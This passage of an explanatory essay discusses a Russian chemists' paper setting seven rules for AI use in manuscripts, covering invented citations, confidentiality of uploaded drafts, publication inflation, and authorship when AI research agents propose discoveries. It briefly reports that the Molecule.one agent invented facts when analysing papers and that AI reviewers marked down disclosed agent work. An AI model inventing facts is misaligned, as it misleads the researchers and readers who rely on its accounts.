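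The signatories have a reasonable reply to the objection, because their rules do not depend on detectors. Under VALENCE, a person is responsible for an article's arguments and data, however the text was produced. An editor who finds an invented spectrum doesn't need to prove that AI made it, since the authors are at fault in either case. Some organisations already treat references this way, without requiring anyone to establish who wrote the text. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers, and the organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers. They also cite a Nature report that researchers who use invented references face a ban from arXiv.

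The reply is weaker when nobody acts on errors that come to light. Topaz said that 98.4% of the papers his audit flagged had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that cites a non-existent Nature article attributed to one of the site's founders. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, although the supposed author had good reason to complain. Responsibility will not deter careless authors who see that errors have no consequences, though it can guide careful ones without enforcement. Tikhomirova's point about disclosure stands, because editors have no reliable way to tell when an author has failed to disclose AI use.

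### What can happen to a manuscript in an outside service

A breach of confidentiality can do harm even if the published article is flawless. The company behind an online chatbot normally stores a pasted manuscript with the rest of the conversation. Some consumer services use conversations to train later models unless the user opts out, while business contracts usually prohibit this. Employees or contractors may also read some conversations to investigate abuse or rate the answers.

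A leak is a realistic danger. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Most strangers would have no use for a draft about catalysts, but a competing laboratory or company might.

Authors may worry more that the model will learn their results and repeat them to a rival. This is possible if the company trains on the conversation, but unlikely for a single draft, because models mainly reproduce text that occurred many times in their training data. If it did happen, it would be hard to undo, because the company can delete a stored conversation but has no simple way to remove one document's influence from a trained model.

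The upload itself can also be a breach. A contract with an industrial partner may forbid sending data to any third party, whether or not anyone at the AI company reads it. For a patent, much may depend on whether the company has promised to keep the text secret. Before uploading, the author should find out how long the service keeps the text, whether it trains on it and who may read it.

Authors do not control every copy of their manuscript. Sorokina kept hers on the institute's server, but once she submits it, a referee who wants a quick summary could paste the whole text into a public chatbot. VALENCE is advice to authors, so journals have to deal with this risk in their instructions to referees.

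## October to December 2026: reactions, and AI that does more than assist

By early December 2026, no Russian journal, institute or funder appeared to have announced adopting the seven rules, and the press had reported no resolution by the Academy. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education, which publicised the paper in early October, does not seem to have recommended the rules to its institutes.

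Two months is a short time for an editorial board to act, and a journal can change its instructions to authors without announcing it. The lack of an announcement matters most at the journals that Egorov, Ananikov and Tsivadze edit, because adding the rules to a submission form there would show that the three meant the paper as more than advice.

Russian scientists do not seem to have published much criticism of the rules either. The closest is Tikhomirova's objection that people should judge ideas instead of labelling text. The lack of criticism probably doesn't mean that scientists generally agree with the rules. A chemist who thinks AI has no place in a manuscript has little reason to argue in print with two vice-presidents over optional advice, and much of the advice was already standard at international publishers.

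### Two signatories on their own tools

Gorbunova defended the paper in Kommersant on 26 October, mainly answering people who would rather not talk about AI at all. She said that vacuum cleaners and washing machines free time for other things, and that it is pointless to pretend people do not already use tools such as built-in translators.

The washing machine comparison is a good argument against embarrassment, but it makes AI sound safer than it is. Anyone can see whether a washed shirt is clean. When a model drops "in acid" from a sentence about catalysts, the sentence still reads well and the author finds the error only by checking the original, so using AI requires a rule like Verify.

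Kalmykov gave a narrower example on 4 December, at a session on doctoral training during the Congress of Young Scientists in St Petersburg. He said AI formats his reports to the state standard in "exactly five minutes". RIA Novosti added that he does not use it this way for their content. Russian standards for research reports cover details including the title page, the order of the parts and the numbering of headings. Formatting is tedious and mistakes in it rarely do much harm, so this is among the safest uses of AI for a scientist. He would still need to read the result, because a program that reformats a reference list can also change a reference.

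In its headline, RIA Novosti wrote that the vice-president "признался" (admitted, or confessed) that he delegates formatting to AI. Moskovsky Komsomolets had used the same verb in its October headline about what many people do but are afraid to admit. In a paper he signed two months earlier, Kalmykov had told colleagues to be open about AI, yet his own openness was still news. Newsrooms seem to have got used to labelling AI work sooner than scientists have. RIA Novosti's page opens with a two-point summary labelled as the work of the agency's own AI, and RT illustrated Larina's article on the rules with a picture captioned as AI-generated.

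### Why responsible authors can still write too much

Gorbunova's remark about free time points to a problem that the seven rules don't address. Researchers can use the time AI saves them to work in the laboratory, but they can also use it to write another manuscript. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models speed up manuscript production.

VALENCE does nothing to slow this, because its rules apply to each article separately and don't limit how many an author can write. Checking takes time, but usually less than AI saves. Suppose a chemist needs 60 hours to write up a result without AI. If she needs 15 with AI, plus 10 for the checks the rules require, she can follow every rule and still write more than two articles in the time one used to take.

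In experimental chemistry she would soon run out of results, because the laboratory work takes months. That limit doesn't apply when most of the work is writing. The clearest example in chemistry is the review article, which needs no laboratory and is what Uspekhi Khimii publishes.

A paper can also be honest and contain very little. A chemist could divide one study of a catalyst into four articles, one for each concentration of acid, with every number correct, every reference real and all use of AI disclosed. Each article would even meet the last of the seven rules, which requires originality, because it would contain something new. Advice to individual authors works badly in cases like this, because the author gains four publications while most of the extra work falls on referees and readers, who have no more time than before.

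A journal could limit how many papers each author submits, but this would hold back a productive group with three good papers while letting through a single dull one. Employers and funders could do more, since they decide whether an author gets any credit for a fourth thin article.

### Ananikov's ten hours

Ananikov advises colleagues on their manuscripts and also works with AI that helps make discoveries. On 30 November, AiF's *ИИ за 10 часов выполнил работу, на которую ушло бы 80 лет* (2026) ("AI did in 10 hours work that would have taken 80 years") reported his account of Russian scientists who used a neural network to find a new chemical reaction in six days instead of two or three years.

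The two comparisons can't be measuring the same thing. Cutting two or three years to six days is a speedup of roughly 120 to 180 times, while cutting 80 years to 10 hours is a speedup of about 16,000 times, even at only 2,000 working hours a year. The larger figure presumably describes one step, such as a calculation or a data search. The smaller one describes the whole route to a reaction, which probably includes laboratory work that a computer can't speed up.

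In February, GxP News' *Russia develops AI assistant that accelerates discovery of new reactions 180-fold* (2026) described one such step, an algorithm from the Zelinsky Institute that predicts the course of cycloadditions. In these reactions, molecules, or parts of one molecule, join into a ring without forming intermediate fragments. The Russian Science Foundation's press service said that the algorithm cut the time needed from 3.5 years to one week, and that chemists had already used it to find unknown reactions that may be useful for antitumour drugs. The figures are so close to Ananikov's that he may have been describing the same work.

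A second program, a search engine built by Ananikov's group, can find signs of new reactions in stored mass spectra without a new experiment. According to Skoltech's *AI to find new chemical reactions in data archives* (2025), a laboratory accumulates terabytes of these spectra within a few years. Chemists usually look in them for the product they expected and leave the other peaks unexplained. The program's analysis takes a few days and would take hundreds of years by hand, according to Skoltech's *A unique machine learning-based search engine*.

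Such comparisons overstate the program's value, because no chemist would have spent hundreds of years reading old spectra. The program did work that people had left undone. A better measure would be the number of reactions it found that chemists then confirmed in the lab.

Kommersant introduced its interview with Gorbunova by promising her reasons why AI will not replace researchers and the story of a first-year student who discovered a new class of compounds because they did not know the "correct" spectrum. A more experienced chemist would presumably have dismissed the odd spectrum as a mistake, and a model trained on known compounds might too. But Ananikov's search engine is useful because it examines signals that chemists have ignored. The story is a good reason to investigate unexpected results, whether a student or a program notices them.

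In Ananikov's classification, the search engine is an "AI Analyst", the middle of three levels. It does not threaten the usual idea of authorship, because chemists decide what to look for and what the answer means.

### A reaction that a model proposed

A test that began on 2 October, the day Moskovsky Komsomolets reported the seven rules, came closer to his third level, the "AI Researcher". The Polish company Molecule.one had combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with its own platform, Maria, and an automated laboratory. InternetUA's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026) ("AI brings 'alien science' closer") gives the company's account second-hand. The researchers asked the system to find a way to join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond by removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule. Drug makers need compounds of this kind.

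The system proposed a reaction within three days. On 12 October it produced a plan for 384 experiments in half an hour, which chemists checked and corrected. The first round still went badly because two of the starting materials were incompatible in most of the experiments, a problem neither the chemists nor the AI had detected. One experiment without the component that caused the problem worked, and the chemists and the AI based a second series on it. That series gave the desired compound in 37 of 96 attempts. By 1 November the researchers had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

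The AI also invented facts when it analysed scientific papers, and the researchers concluded that it was too early to give such systems full control of experiments. Still, it had supplied the central idea and the first version of the plan. People set the goal, corrected the plan and helped rescue the project when the first round failed. Going by press accounts of VALENCE, the rules do not clearly forbid this as long as people judge the results, though "assistant" is an odd word for a system that supplied the central idea.

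On 28 November Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko called "AI as co-author of scientific discoveries" the main trend of the year, RIA Novosti reported. He thought AI was unlikely to replace scientists soon, but said that powerful models working as agents were already changing how scientists search for new knowledge. The 24 chemists refuse to call AI a co-author, though Chernyshenko was probably not thinking of author lists.

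### Who answers for an AI research agent

The 2023 dispute over authorship was about chatbots that helped with writing. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) takes up the question for systems that can do research independently. The article went online in Frontiers in Genetics on 15 September, shortly before the chemists published their paper. Pennock expects such agents to change how scientists plan, perform and review research, but argues that the agents still do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also objects to calling the agents "scientists".

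According to the article, people who use the agents must oversee and manage them carefully, disclose accurately and appropriately what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. For the nitrogen reaction, this would mean correcting the experimental plan, telling readers that the AI proposed the reaction, and helping a laboratory that can't reproduce it.

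Careful oversight is probably the hardest of these. Chemists on Molecule.one's project reviewed the plan before the laboratory ran it and still missed the incompatible materials. An agent that can plan 384 experiments in half an hour can easily produce more than its supervisors can check. Pennock leaves the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate the agents' performance to future research, but people probably can't oversee an agent well without knowing how often it is wrong.

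The chemists give nearly the same reason for refusing AI authors. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, they hold that AI cannot bear scientific and legal responsibility for a publication. Pennock's argument rests on moral responsibility rather than the law. Moral responsibility depends on what the system is, including whether it makes sense to blame it, so greater ability alone would not make an AI responsible.

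How much readers need an accountable author varies by field. They need one least in mathematics, where a program called a proof checker can test a formal proof step by step, whoever or whatever wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and someone should be accountable if the paper fails to credit earlier work. In chemistry, no program can confirm from an article that a catalyst really spent forty hours in acid, so readers have to rely on someone who was there, or who kept the instrument's files, and who has something to lose by lying.

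However, readers also use a byline to learn whose work they are reading. Suppose Sorokina, the chemist in the earlier example, asks an agent for a better catalyst. The agent proposes a combination of metals she would never have tried, and it works when she makes it. She and her two colleagues sign the article, and nearly all readers will assume that one of them had the idea. A university may hire her for her originality, and a funder may back her next idea because this one was so good.

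If a doctoral student had supplied the idea and Sorokina had left the student off the paper, an editor could treat the omission as ghost authorship, a form of misconduct. She would have deprived the student of credit and misinformed her readers. An AI system has no career to damage, but omitting it misinforms readers just as much. Tikhomirova told RT that copyright and academic norms should today evaluate ideas above all, which would make the origin of an idea very important.

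Disclosure can tell people who read the whole article more about who did what than listing an AI as an author could. Sorokina might write that the agent proposed twelve combinations, and that she chose one, made it and tested it. Readers would learn much less from "Sorokina, DeepSeek and colleagues", particularly once the same model was listed on thousands of other papers. Listing the model could also tempt the human authors to blame it when something went wrong.

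But most people who come across a paper see its authors' names in a database, reference list or CV and never read the acknowledgements. Ananikov's sample disclosure also works better for translation than for discovery. Sorokina could follow its pattern and write that she used an agent "for work on the literature and initial hypotheses", which would be true but would hide that the main idea was the agent's. She has some reason to be vague, since half of the AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested marked papers down for disclosing an agent's work.

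Disclosure therefore meets the objection only if authors say where the central idea came from in a place people will see, such as the abstract. Many journals already list each author's contributions, usually with the term "conceptualization" for having the ideas. Editors could require authors to state in that list that an AI system proposed the main idea, and keep the byline for people. Zeldina advised Russian journals not to credit a program as a contributor, which makes sense for translation but would hide too much when the program proposed the main idea. Readers who saw only the byline would still give Sorokina too much credit, but anyone who found a mistake in the article would know whom to ask.
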